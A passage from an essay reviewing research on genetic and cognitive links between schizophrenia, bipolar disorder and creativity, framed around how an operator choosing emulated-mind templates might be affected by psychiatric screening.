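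The researchers defined creativity as membership of Iceland's national societies of actors, dancers, musicians, visual artists and writers. The 1,024 members in the sample, a little over 1 per cent of it, had higher scores for both disorders on average than other people. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about five times in a million for schizophrenia and four times in a million for bipolar disorder. *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder predict creativity* (2015) reports in its abstract that the pattern appeared again in four Dutch and Swedish cohorts totalling about 35,000 people, though the statistical evidence was weaker (P = 0.0021 for schizophrenia and 0.00086 for bipolar disorder). In those cohorts the creative group also included people who reported a lot of activity in art, music, dance, writing or theatre.

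The scores explained 0.24 and 0.26 per cent of the variation in membership of an artists' society. The paper's larger figures, 5.5 and 1.2 per cent, are for the disorders and are easy to misread as figures for creativity.

The publicity made the effect sound larger. In its press release, *Genetics of thinking differently* (2015), deCODE genetics, the company that led the research, said society members were 17 per cent more likely than non-members to carry the risk variants. But everyone has a polygenic score, and scores vary by degree, so the figure makes sense as an odds ratio of 1.17 for each standard deviation of the score. With 1,024 artists among 86,292 people, that works out at 0.24 per cent of the variance, which matches the published figure. The average artist scored about 0.16 standard deviations above the average Icelander, and a randomly chosen artist would have a higher score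 than a randomly chosen non-artist about 54 times in 100.

King's College London's *Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder may share genetic roots with creativity*, another press release, placed the artists about halfway between the general population and the patients. But the published odds ratios, 2.22 for schizophrenia and 1.46 for bipolar disorder, suggest that patients are about 0.8 and 0.4 standard deviations above average on the polygenic score for their own disorder. That would put artists only a fifth of the way from the general population to people with schizophrenia, and two fifths of the way to people with bipolar disorder.

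The bipolar score predicted who was an artist as well as the schizophrenia score did, even though it predicted bipolar disorder much less well than the schizophrenia score predicted schizophrenia. This probably means that artistic work has a stronger genetic link to bipolar disorder than to schizophrenia, which fits the Swedish registers, where patients with bipolar disorder did better in creative jobs than patients with schizophrenia. However, the disorders share many variants, so some of the bipolar score's association with being an artist may reflect liability to schizophrenia.

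Power and colleagues checked whether their result arose because artists in a country as small as Iceland are related to patients more often than other people are, and found that this did not account for it. Keller and Visscher (2015), in *Genetic variation links creativity to psychiatric disorders*, a commentary published alongside the study, concluded that genetics is part of the explanation for the overlap. That seems right if the genetic part can be very small.

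### The same British volunteers, two different answers

Two research groups have since used the UK Biobank, a database of DNA, health and lifestyle information from about half a million British volunteers who were 40 or older when recruited. Both groups judged creativity by occupation, but counted different occupations as creative and reached different conclusions about schizophrenia.

In *A genome-wide association study of occupational creativity and its relations with well-being*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separately compared 6,625 people in artistic jobs, 18,225 in science and engineering, and 42,998 senior managers with 57,955 people in routine jobs, such as counter clerks, filing clerks and plastics workers. They left out occupations in between.

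The researchers first estimated heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences. It was 22 per cent for artistic jobs, 18 per cent for scientific jobs and 8 per cent for managerial jobs. These figures cover only common genetic variants, and twin studies give higher ones. The 22 per cent concerns why some people have an artistic job and others a routine one, not how much of a painter's talent comes from her genes. When the researchers built polygenic scores for creative work, the best result was 1.34 per cent of the variance, for holding a leadership position, and most of the scores failed in two smaller American samples. Such scores would therefore give an operator almost no help in choosing creative templates by their DNA.

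Li and colleagues then calculated genetic correlations, which measure how far the genetic influences on two traits overlap. They range from −1 to 1 and are positive when the variants that raise one trait also tend to raise the other. Creative occupations had positive genetic correlations with both schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and the correlation with schizophrenia was larger for artistic jobs than for managerial ones.

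In a 2022 preprint, *Genetic architecture of creativity and extensive genetic overlap with psychiatric disorders*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues rated the jobs of 241,736 people by their probability of being creative. An earlier team had produced these probabilities by labelling 59 occupations as creative and 61 as uncreative, then training an algorithm on job descriptions to rate the rest. People with a higher polygenic score for schizophrenia had slightly less creative jobs, while those with a higher score for bipolar I disorder, the form with full mania, had slightly more creative ones. The negative association with schizophrenia did not hold when the researchers counted only traditional artistic professions. They suspect that people in the arts have a different pattern of risk from people in science and other skilled work. The Icelandic result, which came entirely from the arts, is consistent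 with this.

People with bipolar II disorder have hypomania and depression without full mania. If mild hypomania is what helps creativity, as a popular theory holds, the bipolar II score should predict creative jobs at least as well as the bipolar I score. Kim and colleagues instead found a slight negative association. It was barely significant (P = 0.037) among many tests, and the score was probably a poor one, so the result neither supports nor refutes the theory.

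A few studies go beyond broad job categories. *A comprehensive investigation into the genetic relationship between music engagement and mental health* found that participants with higher scores for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression reported more artistic achievement. Achievements in writing drove the results for schizophrenia and depression, and authors were also the exception in the Swedish registers. The bipolar score was associated with more scientific achievement as well. *Genome-wide association study of school grades identifies genetic overlap between language ability, psychopathology and creativity* examined a genetic factor associated with both better language performance at school and a higher risk of several psychiatric disorders. Among 167,575 American military veterans, those in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media jobs had higher scores on this factor, even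 after adjustment for education. Comparisons with other kinds of work showed that the link was specific to creative jobs. This supports the theory better than Kendler and colleagues' family history results, in which ministers and psychologists had as much risk as artists. It also suggests that the link between psychiatric risk and the arts might have a lot to do with language.

Kim and colleagues also mention an earlier study of 4,664 Han Chinese volunteers, who answered a questionnaire about their own creativity. Those with higher polygenic scores for schizophrenia and depression tended to report more creativity. Takeuchi, Kimura and colleagues (2021), in *Polygenic risk score for bipolar disorder associates with divergent thinking*, reported a link between bipolar risk scores and performance on a laboratory test of idea production. These samples are small for genetics research, but the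 studies are useful because they don't rely on job titles to measure creativity.

### Neuroticism runs the other way

Neuroticism is a lasting tendency to feel anxious, low or easily upset. Li and colleagues found that it had a negative genetic correlation with creative occupations, meaning that genetic variants associated with creative jobs tend to be associated with lower neuroticism. The correlation was also negative for artists, though weaker than for managers.

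This counts against the worry about selecting stable minds, at least if stability means an even temper. Hanson expects copied workers to be "non-neurotic", and an operator who chose them for that would, on these figures, slightly favour the genetic profile of people in creative work. Kim and colleagues found the same for several other conditions that a cautious operator might screen out. The genetic correlation between creative jobs and anxiety disorders was −0.37, for depression it was −0.20, and for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) it was −0.48. The score for ADHD was also the best predictor of creative work among the psychiatric scores they tested, and it explained about 0.25 per cent of the variance. (One exception is endearing. Variants that go with creative jobs also go with worrying too long after an embarrassment.)

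Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern for other conditions, not only psychotic ones. People with higher polygenic scores for anorexia, autism or obsessive-compulsive disorder had slightly more creative jobs, as did people with higher bipolar I scores. Anorexia had a genetic correlation of 0.22 with creative work, nearly twice that of bipolar I disorder. The autism and anorexia results fit the Swedish finding about siblings of people with those conditions. Selection could therefore exclude people suited to creative work who have a genetic liability to any of these four disorders or, in the arts, perhaps to schizophrenia. Screening against inherited risk of every common psychiatric disorder would reduce the supply of such people in some ways and increase it in others, and the increase might be larger.

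### How much the weak scores might hide

These small percentages may understate the link because a polygenic score is an imprecise measure of liability. Varney and colleagues put the heritability of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder at 75 to 80 per cent, so a score that explains 5.5 or 1.2 per cent misses most of what people inherit. If the inherited risk it misses is also linked to creative work, the true link is stronger than 0.25 per cent.

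Genetic correlations avoid this problem because researchers estimate them from all the common variants at once, and the estimates don't shrink when the scores are poor. Squaring the genetic correlation and multiplying by the heritability of the job gives the share of the variation in jobs that is associated with the whole common-variant liability to the disorder. Kim and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.12 between bipolar I disorder and creative work, and a heritability of 8.6 per cent for creative work on their scale, so the share is 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.086, or about 0.1 per cent. Artistic jobs are more heritable and may be more closely connected with the disorder. With the 22 per cent heritability from Li and colleagues and a genetic correlation of 0.3, more than twice the one Kim and colleagues found, the share would be 2 per cent. Rare variants, which none of these studies covers,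 could add something. Even so, nearly all of the difference between artists and other people is unrelated to their inherited risk of these disorders.

### Splitting schizophrenia in two

On average, people with schizophrenia have less education than others and do much worse on tests of memory and speed of thought. Yet some large studies have found that people who carry more of the genetic variants that raise the risk of the disorder stay in education slightly longer, a puzzle that matters for any screen.

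In *Splitting schizophrenia*, Watson, Zvrskovec and colleagues (2026) tested whether genetic risk for schizophrenia combines risk shared with bipolar disorder and risk specific to schizophrenia. Their method, called subtraction, needs only the published effects of each variant on the two traits. Because the genetic correlation between the disorders is about 0.68, they could use a variant's effect on bipolar disorder to calculate its expected effect on schizophrenia. They then subtracted this expected effect, and what remained was specific to schizophrenia.

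Suppose a variant has an effect of 10, on a common scale, on both schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Its bipolar effect predicts a schizophrenia effect of 6.8, so the remaining 3.2 counts as specific to schizophrenia. If a variant has an effect of 10 on schizophrenia and none on bipolar disorder, the whole 10 is specific. If it has an effect of 10 on bipolar disorder and none on schizophrenia, the remainder is −6.8, so it counts as lowering schizophrenia-specific risk even though it doesn't affect schizophrenia. The method splits risk into two statistically unrelated parts, which may not correspond to two separate processes in the brain.

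By this estimate, 46 per cent of the genetic variance in schizophrenia is shared with bipolar disorder and 54 per cent is specific. "Shared" is a loose term here, because the model treats all the genetic risk of bipolar disorder as shared, including any that has little to do with schizophrenia. The researchers identified 78 variants for the shared part. All were already known to affect bipolar disorder, but only 29 were known to affect schizophrenia.

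They then built a polygenic score for each part and tested it in UK Biobank volunteers, using 381,688 people with data on education and 47,307 who had taken a 13-question reasoning test. The last two columns of the table show the change associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Genetic risk | Genetic correlation with IQ | Years of education | Reasoning test, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
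| Schizophrenia, all of it | −0.22 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Schizophrenia-specific part | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| Part shared with bipolar disorder | −0.07 | +0.14 | −0.08 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.07 | +0.14 | −0.07 |

People with more of the shared risk stay in education longer and people with more of the specific risk leave earlier, so the effects cancel out in the ordinary schizophrenia score. The effects are small, since 0.14 years is about seven weeks and the volunteers' years of education had a standard deviation of five.

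People with more shared risk did slightly worse on the reasoning test, despite their extra education. Varney and colleagues found nothing to contradict this. In 4,506 adults and 10,981 children, the bipolar score had no association with any of the mental abilities they tested, while the schizophrenia score was associated with poorer visuospatial skills in the adults and poorer memory, speed and reasoning in the children. Something other than better reasoning therefore keeps people with bipolar liability in education. It could be drive, curiosity, confidence or well-off parents. Watson and colleagues mention creativity as one trait that might explain why schizophrenia risk can go with more education, but they didn't measure it.

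The split suggests that the effect of a screen depends on which risk it removes. Turning away people with high schizophrenia-specific risk would probably not lower the selected group's education or reasoning, and might raise them slightly. A screen for high bipolar liability would exclude some people who are inclined to long study, and perhaps some artists too. A standard schizophrenia score picks up both kinds of risk, so an operator who relied on one would unknowingly exclude both groups.

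### Does the same gene cause both?

These results show that genetic risk for psychiatric illness is associated with creative work, but not that the same variant both raises the risk of psychosis and makes someone inventive. Several other things could produce the association, most obviously family background.

The job measures clearly reflect social class as well as creativity. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the genetic correlation between creative work and hours spent watching television was −0.67, far stronger than the correlation with any psychiatric disorder. Variants associated with creative jobs are also associated with never having smoked, lower rates of obesity and, in the study by Li and colleagues, being tall. Height doesn't make people creative, and together these traits describe a comfortable professional, as one would expect when the comparison group consists of clerks and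 plastics workers. The same problem weakens the favorable finding on neuroticism, since a secure, well-paid job may suit calm people or keep them calm.

Researchers have tried to account for education and intelligence. Kolliakou (2016), summarising the work of Power and colleagues for King's, reports that the association held regardless of how long people had spent at school and university. Kim and colleagues adjusted for years of education and found that their genetic results for creative work hardly changed. Li and colleagues removed the genetic influences on intelligence, and most of the genetic correlations remained, with autism and longevity the main exceptions. When they removed the genetic influences on education instead, a number of correlations were no longer significant. They name risk tolerance, height, income, job satisfaction and occupational status among the traits whose correlations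 remained significant, but not schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

Intelligence, then, does not seem to explain the link between psychiatric risk and creative work, which agrees with the Swedish army test results. Education may explain some of it. But adjusting for years of schooling does not account for financial help from family, such as parents paying a novelist's rent. In Denmark, family money predicted creative jobs far better than family illness did, and none of the genetic studies here took it into account.

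Occupation also may not measure what people achieve. Li and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.68 between intelligence and scientific jobs. *Creative achievement*, a study of the genetics of recorded accomplishment, cites a meta-analysis in which the ordinary correlation between IQ and creative achievement was only 0.17. The two kinds of correlation aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that genes for getting a scientific job overlap heavily with genes for passing exams, and that producing original work depends more on other things.

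Choice of partner can create a genetic correlation between two traits even if no variant affects both. If people with bipolar liability often had children with artists, the children would inherit risk variants from one parent and variants that favour artistic work from the other. After a few generations, the two sets of variants would tend to occur in the same people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of mating may explain some of their results, but nobody has worked out how much of the link with psychosis it could account for.

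Relying on volunteers causes a different problem. People who join the UK Biobank are healthier, better educated and richer than the average Briton, and those who agree to fill in extra questionnaires differ even more. Watson and colleagues found no association between the schizophrenia score and education among all 381,688 volunteers. Among the 125,063 who had also completed an online mental health questionnaire, and who had on average 1.7 more years of education, a higher score went with slightly more education. People with a high inherited risk who are well enough to sign up and keep answering questions have probably done better in life than most people with that risk. A database full of such people would make risk variants look more benign than they are, and could make them look like an advantage. This is less of a worry in Iceland, where such a large part of the population took part.

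Watson and colleagues also used Mendelian randomisation, which treats the variants people happen to inherit as a natural experiment. Liability to bipolar disorder appeared to lead to more education, and genes for education appeared to raise the risk of bipolar disorder (odds ratio 1.34). Each may influence the other, but the same pattern would appear if educated families were better at getting a diagnosis, or if a shared background lay behind both. Neither result remained significant under a stricter method that allows for variants with several effects.

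Comparing siblings would settle much of this. Siblings have the same parents and grow up with much the same money, and chance determines which half of each parent's genes they receive. If the sibling with the higher bipolar score were more likely to become an artist, then class, choice of partner and family culture could not explain it. None of the large studies described here made that comparison. MacCabe and colleagues compared Swedish siblings, but they had school and hospital records and no DNA. Because the effect is small, the test would need a large sample. By a rough calculation, if the whole Icelandic effect came directly from people's own genes, researchers would need about 1,300 pairs in which one sibling is an artist and the other isn't to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

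Even a good sibling study would leave open whether creativity and psychiatric risk depend on each other, because a single variant can have several unrelated effects. A gene that is active all over the brain might make a person's mood less steady through its effect on one set of cells and make her more sensitive to language through its effect on another. The genetic overlap would be real, but neither trait would depend on the other. Kim and colleagues estimated that about 11,700 variants influence creative work or schizophrenia, and that 9,300 of them influence both. Yet the genetic correlation is close to zero, so many of the shared variants must increase creative work and reduce schizophrenia risk, while many others affect both in the same direction. Depression overlapped even more with creative work, at 11,100 of 12,600 variants, and the correlation between them was negative.

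The kind of overlap matters to someone choosing templates. If the variants act through one habit of mind that contributes to both art and illness, a screen that removes the risk also removes the habit. If they affect art and illness by separate routes, a large pool of candidates should include some people with the gift and little of the risk. Both possibilities would produce the same genetic correlation, so the only way to tell them apart is to identify the habit and measure it in healthy people.

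## The cognitive styles that might carry the link: loose association, weak filtering and raised mood

Genetic variants can only help someone write a poem by changing how that person thinks, feels or works. Researchers have proposed three main ways that psychiatric risk could lead to new ideas. People who associate loosely connect things that others keep apart. People with weak mental filters keep noticing what others have learned to ignore. People with raised mood and drive think faster, aim higher and try more often. Healthy people also vary in these styles, so psychologists can test the proposals without studying patients, by checking whether people who show a style more strongly have more ideas or better ones.

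### Loose association

Johnson, Murray and colleagues (2012), in *Creativity and bipolar disorder*, describe two tests meant to measure loose association. In one, participants see three words, such as "mower", "atomic" and "foreign", and look for a word that goes with all three ("power"). In the other, they rate how well things fit a category, such as a bus or a camel as a vehicle. Someone who readily accepts the camel has wider categories than most people, and so more material to combine. The theory is that an ordinary cue brings distant memories to mind as well as close ones, and that some of the distant ones form new and useful combinations.

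Positive schizotypy ought to go with loose association, since a person who finds hidden meaning in a coincidence is connecting things that others treat as unrelated. *High Schizotypal Individuals Are More Creative?* offers some support. People with high schizotypy did better on creativity tasks, and overinclusive thinking, the habit of stretching categories, statistically accounted for part of the difference.

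The best summary of the wider evidence is Acar and Sen's (2013) *A Multilevel Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Creativity and Schizotypy*, which combined 268 results from 45 articles. The overall average correlation between schizotypy and creativity was 0.07, close to zero, but it differed by type of schizotypy. The correlation was 0.14 for positive and impulsive schizotypy (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.17) and −0.09 for negative and disorganised schizotypy (−0.12 to −0.06).

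A correlation of 0.14 means that someone one standard deviation above average in positive schizotypy would be expected to score about two points above average on a creativity test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If two people are picked at random, the one with more positive schizotypy will also be the more creative between 54 and 55 times in 100. The trait explains about 2 per cent of the variation in creativity, roughly eight times as much as polygenic scores explained among Icelandic artists. The correlation may be higher in the arts. *Insomnia and intellect mask the positive link between schizotypal traits and creativity* quotes figures from the same meta-analysis of 0.21 for artistic creativity and 0.06 for general creativity. However, Acar and Sen found that the type of schizotypy was the only study feature that significantly predicted the results, so the gap between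 artistic and general creativity may be due to chance.

Psychologists usually count loose conceptual boundaries, along with poor attention and concentration, as part of a third dimension, disorganised schizotypy. *An Examination of Schizotypy, Creativity, and Wellbeing in Young Populations* defines the dimensions this way. This fits badly with the theory that loose association helps creativity, because Acar and Sen grouped disorganised schizotypy with the negative kind, where the correlation with creativity was below zero. Either loose association doesn't help much, or it helps and the social withdrawal measured alongside it hides the benefit. *Insomnia and intellect mask the positive link between schizotypal traits and creativity* describes evidence for the second explanation. Positive schizotypy went with more output but less originality, while disorganised schizotypy went with more originality.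 If that pattern is right, a pool of templates without disorganised thinkers might lose some original ideas, even though Acar and Sen's meta-analysis suggests it would gain some.

The scoring of the tests is another weak point. Researchers often score originality by rarity, giving a point to any answer that hardly anyone else gave. Using a sock to filter coffee and using one to telephone the dead could both earn the point, though only the first might work. *High Schizotypal Individuals Are More Creative?* cites a meta-analysis of 32 studies on psychoticism, a related trait, in which the overall link with creativity was small. The link was large only when researchers used one particular personality questionnaire and scored the creativity tests for uniqueness. We would expect this pattern if some of the extra "creativity" were merely strangeness.

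People with full schizophrenia score lower on creativity than healthy people, despite their loose associations. *A meta-analysis and systematic review of creativity in schizophrenia* pooled 11 studies of 285 patients and 442 healthy people. The patients scored about 0.8 standard deviations lower on average, and lower in every study. NeuRA's *Creativity*, a summary by an Australian research institute, reports a similar result from 42 studies, a correlation of −0.32 between schizophrenia and creativity. The deficit was larger on tests of verbal fluency, such as naming as many animals as possible, than on tests of divergent thinking. Patients may therefore score badly partly because they find it hard to produce words quickly, whatever the quality of their associations.

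### Weak filtering

People take longer to learn that a sound signals something if they have already heard it many times with nothing following it. Psychologists call this delay latent inhibition. Some people show much less of it than others, and one explanation is that they never learned to ignore the sound.

Badiola-Lekue, Arriola and Rodríguez (2025), in *The relationship between latent inhibition, divergent thinking, and eyewitness memory*, built a video game to measure latent inhibition. They split 116 Spanish students into two groups, and both watched a park scene for about a minute, with instructions to pay attention to everything because it might be useful later. One group also heard a dog bark ten times, with no consequence. Then a baseball player appeared, and the students had to press the space bar to hit 20 balls. Each ball reached the bat 0.17 seconds after it appeared, too fast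 for anyone to react. But a bark came 0.4 seconds before each ball, so students who learned that the bark signalled a ball could swing in time.

Students who had already heard the pointless barks were slower to learn the trick, as the theory predicts. Within that group, those who learned it fastest also did better at thinking of unusual uses for a lunch box, a sock and a sponge, with a correlation of 0.31. Among students who had not heard the early barks, the correlation was 0.09. The researchers took this difference as evidence that the link depends on filtering rather than on being good at video games. It is weak evidence, because with 58 students in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four even if the true correlations were the same.

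Weak filtering could produce ideas by letting an irrelevant sight, sound or memory stay in awareness while a person works on a problem, so that the person connects the two. It could also be a burden, because someone who can't discard anything may end up finding significance everywhere. Patients in the acute phase of schizophrenia show reduced latent inhibition.

*Decreased latent inhibition is associated with increased creative achievement in high-functioning individuals* (Carson, Peterson and Higgins, 2003) prompted most of the interest in this idea. According to Harvard Gazette's *Creativity tied to mental illness* (2003), 182 Harvard students listened to repeated nonsense syllables over background noise while watching yellow lights on a screen. They also took intelligence tests and listed their creative achievements. Across two studies, students with high creative achievement had less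 latent inhibition than those with low achievement, an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.31.

Newspapers and later papers more often repeat another figure from that research. Among 25 students under 21 with unusually high achievement in a single field, low latent inhibition was seven times as common as high. If this is a simple head count, 22 students had low scores and three had high ones, and moving two students from the low group to the high group would cut the ratio to four.

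### Does intelligence turn weak filtering into an advantage?

Carson argues that weak filtering can appear in both psychiatric patients and successful students because other abilities decide the outcome. In her account, which she calls shared vulnerability, creative people and people with psychosis share weak filtering, a liking for novelty, and unusually strong connections between brain areas that don't normally work together. High intelligence, good working memory (holding several things in mind at once) and flexible thinking let a person sort and use the extra material, which overwhelms people without those protections.

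The idea that high intelligence makes weak filtering useful rather than harmful is plausible. It would matter a great deal to anyone choosing templates, because it implies that the risky trait is harmless in the candidates an operator would most want. But the Harvard research can't establish it. The students had an average IQ of about 130, so the researchers could compare very clever people with extremely clever people but learn little about anyone else. To show that intelligence makes the difference, they would have needed to find that weak filterers of average or low intelligence were no more creative than their peers, or were less creative. The Swedish army results broadly fit the idea, since men in creative jobs scored high on intelligence and men with schizophrenia scored low, but the army didn't measure filtering.

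Replications have been few, and they have mostly tested related claims. Kaufman (2009), in *Faith in Intuition Is Associated With Decreased Latent Inhibition*, studied high-achieving adolescents and found weaker filtering among those who said they trusted their feelings when making decisions. A preference for careful reasoning was unrelated to filtering. The study links filtering to intuitive decision-making, which isn't the same as originality.

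Badiola-Lekue and colleagues also point to a flaw in the earlier experiments, most of which gave participants another task while the irrelevant sounds played. Participants may have learned from that task that the sounds didn't matter, so the experiments may have measured how well people follow an instruction about what to attend to. The Spanish game had no such task, which makes its positive result stronger evidence than its small size suggests.

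It remains unclear whether the creative students in these experiments have leaky filters. Badiola-Lekue and colleagues suggest that some people learn quickly in the game because they ignore the useless bark perfectly well, then switch their attention back very fast once it starts to mean something. Zabelina, Saporta and Beeman (2015), in *Flexible or leaky attention in creative people*, suggest that both types exist. They propose that people with real creative achievements may have leaky attention, while people who do well on divergent-thinking tests may have selective attention that they can move easily. *High Schizotypal Individuals Are More Creative?* found that highly schizotypal participants were better than others at inhibiting irrelevant responses, which also fits poorly with leaky filters.

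The Spanish researchers showed students a video of a masked thief stealing a green folder, then asked them to write down what they had seen. Those with weaker latent inhibition mentioned more incidental details, such as a drawn blind or a ball near the window, which supports the idea that they filter out less. If the extra detail fed their imagination, students who mentioned more of it should also have found more uses for a sock. The correlation was in that direction but too small to distinguish from zero (0.13 among all the students).

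An operator would treat the two types of attention very differently. Someone who can't shut out a humming refrigerator might fail a test of steady concentration, while someone who shuts it out but notices at once when the hum changes would score very highly.

### Raised mood and drive

Hypomania could produce more good ideas by producing more ideas overall. Thoughts come faster, confidence rises, and the person censors less and sleeps less. If one idea in twenty is good, someone who has forty ideas in an evening gets two good ones on average, and someone who has twenty gets one. This assumes that the proportion of good ideas stays the same however many a person has, which the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton called the equal odds baseline. Raised mood might also help people follow through on their ideas. An ambitious person who expects to succeed is more likely to finish a novel and to send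 it out again after a rejection.

The same traits can also harm creative work, which needs one stage for generating ideas and another for selecting, correcting and polishing them. *The Manic Idea Creator?* (Forthmann, Kaczykowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a model by Murray and Johnson in which impulsivity helps with generating ideas but harms the polishing, while the drive to achieve helps with the polishing.

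Forthmann and colleagues pooled 13 studies, with 1,857 participants, of bipolar disorder and divergent thinking. People with the disorder or with milder traits of it did better by 0.11 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from that group would outscore a randomly chosen other person about 53 times in 100. The confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.21, so even the existence of a difference is only just established. The results varied with mood:

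| State or group | Difference in divergent thinking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Mild bipolar traits, no diagnosis | +0.17 |
| Diagnosed, mood currently normal | +0.14 |
| Diagnosed, currently manic | +0.25 (could be chance) |
| Diagnosed, currently depressed | −0.51 |

The figures for mania and depression are the least secure in the table because they all come from a single study. If they are right, depression lowers creativity about twice as much as mania could raise it. Most people with bipolar disorder have both mania and depression.

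*Mad genius revisited* (Baas and colleagues, 2016) found a correlation of 0.22 between risk of bipolar disorder and creativity across 28 results from people without a diagnosis. This corresponds to a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations, more than twice the figure Forthmann and colleagues found for mild traits. Forthmann and colleagues accepted only tests of divergent thinking, while Baas and colleagues included people's ratings of their own creativity. Johnson and colleagues report that students at risk of mania tend to describe themselves as creative, and that people prone to mania are unusually confident, especially when in a good mood. Self-belief probably accounts for some of the larger correlation. The same problem affects a survey, described by Forthmann and colleagues, in which 82 per cent of 213 bipolar patients said they were creative during their highs. The survey had no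 comparison group, and nobody assessed the patients' work.

Baas and colleagues fit these results into a theory about motivation. They expected positive schizotypy and bipolar risk to help creativity because both go with a tendency to approach possible rewards. They expected anxiety, negative schizotypy and depressed mood to harm it because these go with a tendency to avoid threats. The correlations had the predicted signs, though the one for depressed mood was tiny (−0.06 over 39 results). The pattern also roughly agrees with the genetic findings, in which variants for anxiety and depression were less common among people in creative jobs.

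### Why creative groups look more troubled than troubled groups look creative

Taylor (2017), in *Creativity and Mood Disorder*, found that the strength of the link between creativity and mood disorder depends on how studies are designed. When researchers began with creative people and counted mood disorders, the creative people had more of them, by 0.64 standard deviations over ten studies. When researchers began with people who had mood disorders and measured their creativity, the difference was 0.08 and could have been chance. In studies that measured both on a scale, the correlation was 0.09. *An Updated Evaluation of the Dichotomous Link Between Creativity and Mental Health* found that the link was stronger for bipolar disorder than for depression alone, and that it appeared only when researchers measured accomplishments or behaviour.

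These results can all be true if people with bipolar disorder are as creative on average as everyone else but vary more. Suppose their standard deviation is 20 per cent larger. About 2.3 per cent of other people would score more than two standard deviations above average, against 4.8 per cent of people with bipolar disorder. Researchers who studied only that top group would find bipolar disorder about twice as common as usual, but they would find no difference if they compared averages. Above three standard deviations, it would be more than four times as common as usual. Biased sampling could produce the same pattern, because small studies of creative people have often used writers, who were an exception even in the Swedish registers.

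*Bipolar disorders and creativity* (Tse, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found creative achievement varied more among people with bipolar disorder. In the paper's own sample, the spread was only 7 per cent larger in this group, which is far too small to explain the link between bipolar disorder and creativity. Nobody has yet measured the spread in a large sample.

### Forty-four writers and painters in Hong Kong

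Tse and colleagues also ran the most direct test so far of whether drive explains the link. They recruited 44 people with bipolar disorder and 69 with no history of mood or psychotic disorder, all ethnic Chinese adults who spent at least two hours a week writing or painting. Participants listed their creative achievements and rated how likely they were to set themselves extreme goals, such as making HK$20 million or more.

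The researchers measured effort by asking participants to choose repeatedly between a small payment for doing nothing and a larger one for squeezing a handgrip at 20 to 80 per cent of their full strength. They measured exploration with a series of blue and orange lights in which one colour came up three times in four. On each turn, participants could either watch the light and learn, or bet on its colour and perhaps win points without seeing the result. The more common colour changed partway through without warning, so people who had stopped watching kept betting on the wrong one.

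On average, participants with and without bipolar disorder did not differ in creative achievement, ambition, willingness to make an effort or exploration. The evidence that the groups had similar achievement was weak. The data were only about twice as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed, and the bipolar group's average was slightly lower. For ambition, the data were about four times as likely if the groups were the same. The bipolar group had also had less opportunity, since 30 per cent were out of work, compared with 4 per cent of the others, and far fewer had a postgraduate degree.

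Ambition was the best predictor of achievement in both groups. Among the 90 more ambitious participants, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder made no difference to achievement. Those willing to squeeze hard had achieved more, but this finding depends on a comparison with only five who were unwilling. Among the 23 less ambitious participants, those with bipolar disorder had achieved less than those without.

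The null result is hard to interpret because everyone in the study was already a practising writer or painter. If bipolar disorder leads people to take up writing, a study of people who already write would miss that effect. Most participants were also not in an episode at the time, so the study concerns the lasting drive of people with the disorder, not hypomania itself. It does suggest that ambition works the same way with or without the illness, so an operator who screened out bipolar disorder could still find ambitious templates.

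Screening on ambition would be different, and might tempt a cautious operator, because high ambition can be an early warning sign of bipolar disorder. Johnson and colleagues describe eight samples of people at risk of the disorder, and one of people with a diagnosis, who had extremely high ambitions for fame and wealth. Such ambitions also predicted who would develop the disorder. But ambition was also the trait that best predicted achievement in Hong Kong.

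### Is openness doing the work?

Positive schizotypy, weak filtering and hypomanic temperament are all more common in people with high openness to experience, a personality trait that combines curiosity, imagination and a liking for new ideas. Openness is among the most consistent predictors of creativity. Johnson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which people in artistic occupations were 0.44 standard deviations higher in openness than others. They were also more impulsive and less conscientious, and these differences were larger.

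If openness produces both the odd beliefs and the new ideas, schizotypy could correlate with creativity without contributing anything to it. If openness correlated at 0.3 with positive schizotypy and at 0.4 with creativity, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.12 (0.3 × 0.4) between them, nearly all of the 0.14 that Acar and Sen found. Among people equally open to experience, the correlation between schizotypy and creativity would fall to about 0.02. The 0.3 and 0.4 are illustrative, but correlations of that size are ordinary in personality research, so the possibility is serious.

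Direct tests of whether openness explains the link give mixed results. Johnson and colleagues describe a study of students in which openness accounted for the link between risk of mania and everyday creative activities such as writing or making things, but not for the link between risk of mania and divergent thinking or how creative the students thought they were. Openness may explain why people with bipolar traits take up creative pursuits, but not why they produce ideas faster. *Vulnerability to Psychopathology and Creativity*, a later test of the theory about approach and avoidance, found that the approach-related risks predicted creativity because they went with a stronger attraction to novelty, which is very close to openness.

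All of these studies measured everything at one time, so they can show that openness, schizotypy and ideas occur together but not which causes which. Painting, for example, may make people more open to odd experiences. A better test, which none of the studies described here has done, would change people's cognitive style and measure the effect on their ideas. In 2003 Carson told the *Harvard Gazette* that she wanted to try this by loosening the attention filter with non-addictive drugs or bright light. She said it might help early in a project and hinder editing.

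Good mental health is also associated with creativity. Acar, Tadik and colleagues, in *Creativity and Well-being*, pooled 26 studies with 8,189 people and found a correlation of 0.14, the same as between positive schizotypy and creativity. By that measure, an operator who chose templates for their contentment would lose no creativity and would probably gain a little.

### Do laboratory tests predict real work?

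Most of the evidence on cognitive styles comes from tests that ask people to list uses for household objects. The value of this evidence depends on whether people who do well on these tests also go on to do creative work.

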